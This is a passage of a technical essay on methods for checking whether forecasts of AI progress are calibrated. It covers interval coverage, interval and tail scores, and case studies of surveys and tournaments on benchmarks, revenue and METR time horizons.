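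AI questions rarely come in a regular sequence, so the practical way to test conditional coverage is to split them into groups. In the tournament, the 80% intervals contained 66% of outcomes for benchmarks, 65% for paper counts, 70% for computing and 80% for economic indicators. Coverage was nearly the same for benchmarks and paper counts, but their misses were mostly in opposite directions, which coverage alone doesn't show. The outcome was above the interval in 8 of the 11 benchmark misses and below it in all 6 paper-count misses.

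With enough outcomes, splitting them into groups can show where intervals are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 AI models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained 79.1% of outcomes, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, gave intervals that contained 61.5%. With 1,000 outcomes the standard error is about one point, so even the best model was clearly overconfident. Coverage also varied with the size of the answer. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but most covered less than 65% of outcomes above 100,000. No collection of human forecasts about AI has nearly enough resolved questions to find a pattern like this.

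### What three quartiles can show

LEAP experts give three quartiles, which divide the possible outcomes into four ranges. If a forecaster is calibrated, outcomes fall in each range a quarter of the time. Counting the outcomes in each range gives a PIT histogram with four bars, and the analyst can test whether the bars are equal using a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom.

A histogram with four bars, one for each quarter of the forecast distribution, is enough to tell the main errors apart. If outcomes follow a bell curve and a forecaster's distributions are half as wide as they should be, the bars contain 37, 13, 13 and 37% of outcomes, from the lowest quarter to the highest. If the width is right but every forecast is one standard deviation too low, they contain 5, 11, 21 and 63%. The middle half of the distribution would contain 26% of outcomes in the first case and 33% in the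 second, so coverage alone could hardly distinguish the two errors with only a few dozen outcomes.

Quartiles have two drawbacks compared with an 80% interval. They can't distinguish a near miss from a huge one, because every outcome above the 75th percentile goes into the same bar. They also require about three times as many outcomes to reveal overconfidence when distributions are half as wide as they should be. In that case, 80% intervals contain 48% of outcomes, a shortfall of 32 points, while the middle half of the distribution falls short by 24 points and its coverage varies more by chance.

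### The interval score

Coverage can't rank forecasters, because anyone can reach 100% with absurdly wide intervals. The usual remedy is the interval score, which is also called the Winkler score. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l
S = (u − l) if y is inside
S = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

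The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each unit by which the outcome lies outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 per unit.

Suppose one person forecasts that a benchmark score will be between 50 and 75%, and another says between 40 and 85%. If the score is 62%, both intervals are penalized only for their width, so the narrow one gets 25 and the wide one 45. If the score is 82%, the narrow interval misses by 7 points and is penalized another 10 for each, which brings its total to 95, while the wide one still gets 45. The narrow interval loses its advantage once the outcome is 2 points outside it.

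The penalty of 2/α gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the interval they actually believe. For an 80% interval, raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the score, where lower is better, but subtracts 10 if the outcome lies above the interval. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of that is more than 10%. The best upper end is therefore the forecaster's own 90th percentile, and by the same argument the best lower end is the 10th.

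When questions have different units, the largest numbers dominate an average of these scores. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the interval's ends and the outcome first, so that a miss counts relative to the size of the numbers. If someone had forecast AI revenue of $10 to $25 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, the log score would be ln(25/10) + 10 ln(30.4/25), or 2.9. An interval of $8 to $35 billion would score 1.5. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better score, because its intervals were wide on the questions that needed wide intervals.

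Allen and colleagues split the average interval score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the best single interval for all questions. Discrimination is how much that score could improve if the forecaster knew which questions need higher, lower, wider or narrower intervals. Miscalibration is how much the score worsens when a forecaster has that knowledge but puts the ends of the intervals in the wrong places. The weather forecaster who gives the same range every morning in July has no miscalibration and no discrimination. Estimating these three parts requires a long record of intervals and outcomes, but the largest survey on AI progress with published coverage has only seven outcomes.

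### The AI Digest survey for 2025

That survey, the AI Digest survey of 421 people, closed in January 2025 and let respondents add an 80% interval to their central forecast on seven questions. Five were about benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems, on which human experts score 1), Cybench (tasks from cybersecurity competitions) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). The other two asked about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI published the results.

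| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing it | Valid intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% | 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% | 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% | 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% (first recorded as 66.3%) | 85.8% | 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% | 132 |
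| AI company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% | 111 |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% | 111 |

On average across the seven questions, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The average was 81% for the five benchmarks and 65% for the other two questions. The overall and benchmark averages are well above the tournament's 68%, and they come from a year when AI improved very quickly. But only 35 to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may think about uncertainty more carefully than the rest.

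The clear failure was revenue, which grew 4.8-fold, from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to about $31 billion, while many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so the main problem was that respondents underestimated growth. A respondent with a central forecast of $16 billion needed an upper end almost twice as high to include the outcome. An 80% interval for the following year is unlikely to extend that far unless the forecaster seriously considers that growth might speed up.

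The median forecast for public concern was proportionally even further off, at more than three times the outcome, yet 73% of the intervals contained the outcome. This is probably because the outcome was close to the starting value, and many people set the bottom of their range at or near the current value. For revenue, they had no similarly obvious value to use as the top of their range.

On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI concluded from the written explanations that some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and that many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. Wider intervals based on past scores wouldn't necessarily have fixed the second mistake, because it was about companies' behavior.

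Of the four percentage benchmarks, FrontierMath had the most accurate median forecast but only the third-highest coverage. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. By AI Futures Project's count, 138 of the 413 forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after. The median of the early forecasts was about 30% below the outcome, and the median of the later ones was about 10% above it. So the overall median was accurate partly because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions, and the coverage figure mixes forecasts made with very different information.

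The 85.8% coverage for OSWorld probably refers to an outdated outcome, because Epoch AI corrected the outcome in its main table but the appendix that reports coverage still discusses the old value. With the new outcome, intervals that end between the two values would become misses, and any that begin between them would become hits. Coverage would most likely fall, since the median forecast was 60%. If it fell by 10 points, the average over the seven questions would drop only from 77% to 75%, and the average for benchmarks from 81% to 79%.

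### Seven outcomes, not nine hundred

About 702 of the survey's 906 valid intervals, or 77.5%, contained the outcome. If the intervals were independent tests, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and 77.5% would be almost two standard errors below 80%. The same calculation for single questions would show that respondents were significantly too cautious about SWE-bench and far too confident about revenue.

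The calculation is wrong because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. If the three companies' revenue had grown 2.5 times instead of 4.8 times, it would have reached $16 billion, the median forecast, and far more of the 111 intervals would have contained it, even though the respondents would have been no better at judging uncertainty. Adding a thousand respondents would have measured the crowd's opinion of 2025 revenue more precisely, but their intervals would still have been tested against only one year's revenue.

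Coverage across people is the share of a group whose intervals contain a single outcome. Calibration concerns coverage across questions, which is the share of outcomes that one forecaster's intervals contain. If everyone in a group gives the same calibrated 80% interval on each question, coverage across people is either 0 or 100% every time, and only the average over many questions approaches 80%. The survey's percentages lie between 0 and 100% because respondents gave different intervals. Coverage across people can also be exactly 80% on one question when nobody is calibrated, for instance if four fifths of the group always give enormous ranges and the rest always give tiny ones.

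Seven questions are too few to show much about any one respondent's calibration. If the outcomes are independent, a calibrated respondent has an 85% chance of getting at least five of them inside their 80% intervals. A respondent whose 80% intervals really contain only 60% of outcomes still has a 42% chance, so getting five is consistent with either. The respondents' records also can't be pooled as if they were separate experiments, because they all depend on the same seven events.

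A more realistic margin of error comes from treating the seven percentages in the table as seven observations. They have a standard deviation of 11 points, which gives their average a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 87%. This range is consistent with good calibration and with a fair amount of overconfidence. Even this interval is too narrow, because the same few AI models set most of the benchmark records, and a year of unexpectedly fast or slow progress would have moved all five benchmarks together.

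The only way to narrow the range is to collect more outcomes. AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a second survey that closed on January 25, 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its coverage can be computed after the year ends. Forecasts for a second year are more useful than forecasts from a second group of people for the same year, because the shocks that affect all of a year's questions will differ.

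### The record in economics

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found much worse coverage than the AI Digest survey's. It analyzed a quarterly survey in which American finance chiefs gave an 80% interval for the stock market's return over the next year. Across ten years and more than 13,300 forecasts, the intervals contained the outcome only 36% of the time. Here too, many forecasts share outcomes. They come from about 40 surveys, and each one-year return overlaps with the next three, so the record contains only about ten separate years of returns, including the crash of 2008. Even so, a shortfall of 44 percentage points is hard to attribute to bad luck.

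Professional forecasters also tend to be overconfident about inflation and growth. Giordani and Söderlind (2003), in *Inflation forecast uncertainty*, found that individual respondents to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters underestimated how uncertain inflation was. Diebold and colleagues found underconfidence in the later years of the same survey, but they tested the average of the respondents' distributions, which is wider than a typical respondent's own. For the euro area, Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2015), in *Density characteristics and density forecast performance*, found that many forecasters could have improved their forecasts by making their distributions wider.

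Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty*, found that US forecasters were overconfident at horizons of a year or more but underconfident at short ones, because their errors shrank faster than their stated uncertainty as the outcome approached. The AI Digest questions have horizons of about a year, near the point where this finding suggests overconfidence begins. The good coverage on the benchmark questions is therefore somewhat surprising, but five related outcomes are too few to conclude that AI forecasters are better calibrated than economists.

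Economists can also base ranges on past forecast errors rather than on anyone's sense of uncertainty. Reifschneider and Tulip's *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook* describes how the US Federal Reserve does this. For each variable and horizon, the Fed calculates the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of several forecasters' predictions over about twenty years. A range extending one root mean squared error on either side of the forecast should contain the outcome about 70% of the time, if future errors resemble past ones and are roughly normally distributed.

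On the four percentage benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, outcomes differed from the median forecasts by −7, +20, +13 and +1 points, for a root mean squared error of 12 points. Under the Federal Reserve's approach, an 80% interval for a benchmark a year ahead would then extend about 16 points either side of the forecast. But even if the four errors were independent and normally distributed, they would be consistent with a typical error of anywhere from 7 to 35 points. They also come from a single year, whereas the Federal Reserve relies on twenty years of errors, and AI forecasters have no comparable record. The method also fails near 0 and 100%, where errors can't be symmetrical.

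### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

A forecast for the end of 2026 raises another difficulty because its outcome is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses the abilities of AI models as a "time horizon", which is unrelated to a forecast's horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has AI agents attempt more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a human expert. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%.

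Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Because the forecast is for the longest time horizon reached, the outcome can't be lower than that unless METR revises the result, so the public's median was already too low.

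The medians of the experts and superforecasters were almost certainly too low as well. METR's next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20 and presented new evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the 80% time horizon grew at this rate from May 8, it passed 3.4 hours within about two weeks and will be about 14 hours at the end of the year. For September 1, this rate implies about 6 hours, while *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 26.7 hours, reconstructed from an index of many benchmarks instead of METR's own tests. Naam thinks such figures greatly exaggerate the length of real work that AI can do. Both estimates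 for September are well above what the median expert expected for the end of December.

The same survey asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. At the reported doubling rate, a model would have reached that horizon in early October 2026.

None of this shows yet whether the panel's intervals were too narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians, but a coverage test needs each person's quartiles. An expert with a median of 3.4 hours would need a 75th percentile of at least 14 hours, about four times the median, for the 14-hour outcome to fall in the middle half of their distribution. It seems unlikely that most of the panel went that high, but outcomes fall above a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the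 time. The experts were all forecasting the same outcome, so even if many of them missed, that would count as only one surprise.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a forecast that Cotra, an AI researcher now at METR, made in January 2026 of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The forecast's median was 24 hours, and its 60% interval, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, ran from about 15 to about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that refers to a 50% success rate, the outcome is around the top of Cotra's interval, with several weeks of the year left.

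Measurement error alone could put a result this close to the edge inside or outside the interval. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, although the November update added longer ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so forecasts of the growth rate are easier to check than forecasts of the level.

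The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the new estimates, going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who sets an interval by counting doublings could therefore be right about how fast AI is improving and still get the interval's width wrong.

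METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's entire forecast range of 15 to 40 hours. We can use METR's published estimate to score the forecast as a hit or a miss, but the measurement is too uncertain to establish whether the model's true time horizon was inside Cotra's range.

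## Checking the tails: outcomes that forecasters thought unlikely

A forecast distribution can be about right near its center but badly wrong in its tails. Suppose a forecaster always gives a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation, but outcomes follow a distribution with heavier tails (a Student t with five degrees of freedom). The forecaster's 80% intervals will contain 84% of outcomes and the 90% intervals 91%, so a coverage test would suggest that the forecaster is slightly too cautious. But outcomes more than three standard deviations from the mean, which the forecaster expects once in 370 questions, will happen once in 85. Outcomes more than four standard deviations away will happen over fifty times as often as forecast. Anyone preparing for a sudden jump in AI capabilities depends on the tails of the forecast, which the tests described so far hardly examine.

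### How many questions a tail test needs

The simplest tail test is a count. The analyst picks a tail in advance, such as the top 5% of every forecast distribution, and counts the exceedances, meaning the outcomes that land in it. This is the coverage test applied to one end of the distribution. Because exceedances are rare, it needs many more questions. If the forecaster promises a rate of p₀ and the true rate is p₁, the approximate number of independent questions needed is

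N = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The table shows how many questions are needed to detect that outcomes land in a tail twice as often as forecast. The numbers are for a one-sided test that wrongly rejects a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time and detects the miscalibrated one 80% of the time.

| Promised rate | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
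| 10% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |

Over 150 questions, a calibrated forecaster should see about 7 or 8 outcomes in a 5% tail, while a forecaster whose tail really holds 10% of outcomes should see about 15. Having no outcomes in the tail over a few questions is very weak evidence of calibration. If a forecaster's "1% tail" really holds 5% of outcomes, there is still a 36% chance that none of 20 outcomes will fall in it. These figures are for independent questions, and AI questions from the same year are not independent.

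The Metaculus tournament has 69 questions, enough to detect outcomes landing in a 10% tail twice as often as they should, but not enough to detect a doubled rate in a smaller tail. The two 5% tails together contained 15 outcomes, when about 7 would be expected if the forecasts were calibrated. The chance of 15 or more would then be about 0.3%, assuming the questions are independent. Excluding the three outcomes at the boundary of Metaculus's range leaves 12 of 66, and the chance rises to 3%. The tails therefore look too thin, but the tournament's repeated questions are not independent, so both percentages are too low.

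### Whether surprises happen, and how far they go

A forecaster can have a flat PIT histogram and still give the wrong probabilities to extreme outcomes. Suppose the benchmark score on each question is equally likely to fall anywhere from 50 to 60%. On half the questions, the forecaster considers every score from 40 to 60% equally likely, and on the other half, every score from 50 to 70%. The PITs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 for the low forecasts and between 0 and 0.5 for the high ones, so the pooled histogram is flat. But the true chance of a score above 59% is 10%, while the low forecasts put it at 5% and the high ones at 55%, for an average of 30%.

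Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, use an example of this kind to argue that tails need their own definition of calibration. They divide the problem in two. One part is occurrence, or how often outcomes pass a high threshold t. For N questions, the occurrence ratio is

(number of outcomes above t) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t))

The denominator is the sum of the forecast probabilities of passing the threshold. A ratio above 1 means that extreme outcomes happened more often than forecast. In the example above, the ratio is one third.

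The other part is severity, or how far past the threshold the outcomes go. For each outcome y above t, the analyst calculates an excess PIT:

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The excess PIT is an ordinary PIT for the part of the distribution above the threshold, so its values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters in the scoring example both center a benchmark score on 60%, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. If the threshold is 80% and the actual score is 90%, the excess PIT is 0.94 for the wide forecast and above 0.9999 for the narrow one. A forecaster is tail calibrated if, as the threshold rises toward the largest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the excess PITs become uniform.

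Both checks are needed. A forecaster who gives every extreme outcome half its true probability will have uniform excess PITs, because the tail has the right shape and only its size is wrong. A forecaster can also predict the right number of extreme outcomes overall but expect them on the wrong questions. The occurrence ratio is then 1, but the excess PITs cluster near 1 because the outcomes are much more extreme than the forecasts allowed.

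AI questions come in different units, so each question needs its own thresholds, such as the forecast's 10th and 90th percentiles. In the Metaculus tournament, 8 outcomes landed above the 90th percentile and 14 below the 10th, with about 7 expected in each tail. The occurrence ratios (observed over expected) are therefore 1.2 at the top and 2.0 at the bottom, or 1.7 at the bottom without the three boundary cases. If the forecasts also got severity right, meaning how far into the tails outcomes fall, half of these 22 outcomes should lie beyond the 5th or 95th percentile. In fact 15 did, or 12 of 19 without the boundary cases, and a calibrated forecaster would get at least 12 of 19 about 18% of the time. There is some evidence that outcomes landed in the tails too often, but little evidence that those outcomes fell too far into them.

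### Why surprises alone cannot grade forecasters

Looking back at the most surprising events in AI and asking who predicted them is a mistake. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues cite the economists who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A higher court later acquitted the scientists.

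Their simulation has 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and some noise. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster sees the signal and gives the correct distribution around it. An unconditional forecaster ignores the signal and always gives the distribution of all outcomes. An extremist sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average score, where lower is better.

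| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only the largest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst across all outcomes but the best on the largest 5%. The log score shows the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues found that the reversal disappears when the signal is strong enough, so judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes is most misleading when outcomes are hard to predict, as they are for most AI questions a year or more ahead.

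A proper score stops being proper when the analyst multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome. If the true density is g and the weight is w, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a density proportional to w × g. When only outcomes above a threshold count, forecasters do best by putting all the probability above the threshold, however likely they think lower outcomes are.

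The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, emphasizes the tail without this flaw:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The weight now applies to the thresholds x inside the integral instead of to the outcome y. If w(x) is 1 above some level r and 0 below it, every question is scored, but only on the forecast's probabilities of passing r and higher levels. The extremist loses points whenever they forecast an extreme outcome and an ordinary one occurs. Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed a version that weights quantiles of the forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes it as generally less useful because it focuses on parts of the forecast distribution rather than on particular outcomes.

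The threshold-weighted CRPS is still a weak test of how thin a tail is. In the example with two benchmark forecasts centered on 60%, the wide forecast gives a 2.3% chance to a benchmark score above 80%, and the narrow one gives about 1 in 30,000, which is lower by a factor of about 700. Their threshold-weighted CRPS values barely differ when r is 80%. If the benchmark score is 90%, the wide forecast gets 9.8 and the narrow one 10.0, and if it is 63%, both get almost exactly zero.

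Other scores can't fully solve this problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues cite a theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper score can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong kind of tail, and they extend it to sets of scores. Giving the tail more weight also can't make up for a lack of extreme outcomes. When Lerch and colleagues compared a bell curve with a heavier-tailed alternative, using samples expected to contain about five tail outcomes, tests based on the ordinary log score did at least about as well as tests based on weighted scores.

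Analysts can test unlikely outcomes by grouping questions by the forecast instead of by the outcome. They list every case in which forecasters gave a result a probability of, say, 10% or less, and only then count how many of those results happened. The list includes unlikely results that never happened, which get little attention, and results that would mean unusually slow progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) follows a similar principle on a small scale. After AI results in mathematics seemed to have overtaken one forecast from January 2026, it scored all ten qualitative forecasts in the set, not just the one that had apparently failed.

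### The Hypermind forecasts

The best-known failure in AI forecasting involves very few questions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports the results for June 30, 2022.

| Benchmark | Central forecast | Outcome | Position in the 90% interval |
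|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

The MATH forecast was far too low. The best score when the contest began was 6.9%, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of the forecasters considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a forecast of 2026 performance on MATH, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

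Two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would do at least that badly 5% of the time even if the four benchmarks were independent. Most of the evidence against the forecasters comes from the size of their miss on MATH, which depended on timing. Google's new model scored 50.3%, a result released on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the miss would have been smaller or might not have happened.

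Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made forecasters look more overconfident than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that without the limit the MMLU outcome would have been inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH outcome would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain the smaller miss, on MMLU, but probably not the larger one, on MATH.

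The results were less one-sided the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared several sets of forecasts for June 30, 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score fell within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but they missed badly on MMLU again. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% while the contest was still open. Steinhardt had publicly called this too low because combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. Steinhardt's own forecasts came from a one-hour exercise with a research group, described in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

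The forecasters had much the same information, but the MMLU result fell in the middle of some of their distributions and far outside others. It was in Hypermind's tail partly because of its forecasters' judgment, not just because AI progress was surprising. But two benchmarks are far too few to show that Steinhardt or Metaculus had calibrated tails.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

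The other much-cited evidence that forecasters were surprised comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved. The institute reports the probabilities that each group gave to four AI outcomes. For the benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. The last row is for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

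| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a calibrated forecaster, numbers like these should spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average about 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get an average as low as the superforecasters' about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

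Whether the superforecasters' tails were miscalibrated depends on where the tail begins. Only the Olympiad result fell in the top 5% of their probability distributions. A calibrated forecaster would have at least one such result in four about 19% of the time, so this is unremarkable. But three of the four results fell in the top 10%, and a calibrated forecaster would have at least three there only 0.4% of the time. Because the cutoff can change the conclusion, analysts should choose it before they see the outcomes. For the experts, no result fell in the top 5% and one fell in the top 10%.

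All of these calculations treat the outcomes as independent, but the same rapid improvement in large language models raised all four results. If that improvement explains everything, the superforecasters had a single surprise, to which they gave a probability of roughly 10%, and one such surprise is weak evidence. The truth is probably between that case and full independence.

The tails also moved a good deal during the tournament. In the opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was a score of 55%. Many had apparently overlooked Minerva, the Google model that had just raised the record from 7 to 50%, and AI systems passed 55% by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage, but in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would finish above the superforecasters' new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that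 the MMLU score would. Going by the Institute's figures, neither did, since the superforecasters had given both actual results a probability above 5%.

The experts put their 95th percentile for MATH at a score of 95%, while Steinhardt, with nearly the same median, put it at 97.5%. Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. Steinhardt thought that most novices underestimate how wide a forecast interval needs to be. Near the top of a benchmark's scale, raising the 95th percentile by 2.5 points can halve the chance that the outcome exceeds it.

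Experts did better on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the AI result doesn't show that experts are generally better at forecasting. The group of AI experts may also have been very small, since Hadshar counts only five to nine domain experts on the tournament's questions about the arrival of advanced AI.

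Some outcomes on other subjects fell in the opposite tail, with slower progress than forecasters expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Adjusting these climate forecasts toward faster progress because the forecasters had underestimated AI would have made them less accurate.

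The tournament also included many unlikely events that did not happen. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumes no change, or a rule that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions on which rare events did not occur or slow trends continued. A rule that assumes no change scores very well on rare events until one happens, so its good average score can't show that it handles tails well.

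The Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the same record is little help in deciding whose views on the distant future to trust.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

A newer forecast turned out too cautious about mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven famous questions as the Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and people had solved only one by 2025. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by various dates (LEAP, 2025). Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% by 2040, and Bazir's news summary of the survey gives 20% by 2030. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining problems.

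The experts' 20% is not a small probability, so an AI solution by the end of 2030 would not in itself be another failure in the tail. The result is more surprising because it came so early. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they would have given about 5% to an AI solution by November 2026. They probably expected the chance to rise over time, in which case they would have given less. The survey didn't ask about 2026, so an analyst has to assume how the probability was spread over time to say whether this was a 5% event or a 1% event.

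Metaculus users were somewhat less surprised. As of November 2025, the 61 forecasters on a page by the user isinlor (2020) gave a 25% chance that someone would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem by October 2028, and a 50% chance by September 2031. Spreading the probability evenly over time puts about 10% on the year to November 2026. The forecast is not quite comparable, because it included solutions by people without AI.

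A quarter of the experts gave a probability below 30% for 2040, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Because the problem has been solved, an expert who said 81% gets a log score of 0.21, and one who said 30% gets 1.20. But one question isn't enough to establish that the optimists are better calibrated. Someone who expects AI to achieve every milestone early would also have scored well here, for the same reason that the extremist won in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues.

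Whether a forecast turns out to be right can depend on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030. The proof alone doesn't settle the question, since journals can take years to check and publish a major result.

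### Tails that the survey never asked for

A survey that asks only for quartiles doesn't show how likely forecasters thought extreme outcomes were. Suppose an expert forecasts the combined revenue of several AI companies, with quartiles of $50, $60 and $70 billion, and the outcome is $100 billion. To estimate how unlikely the expert thought this was, the analyst has to fit a probability distribution to the three quartiles, but many distributions fit them exactly and give different probabilities for revenue of $100 billion or more.

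| Curve through the quartiles | Implied chance of more than $100 billion |
|---|---|
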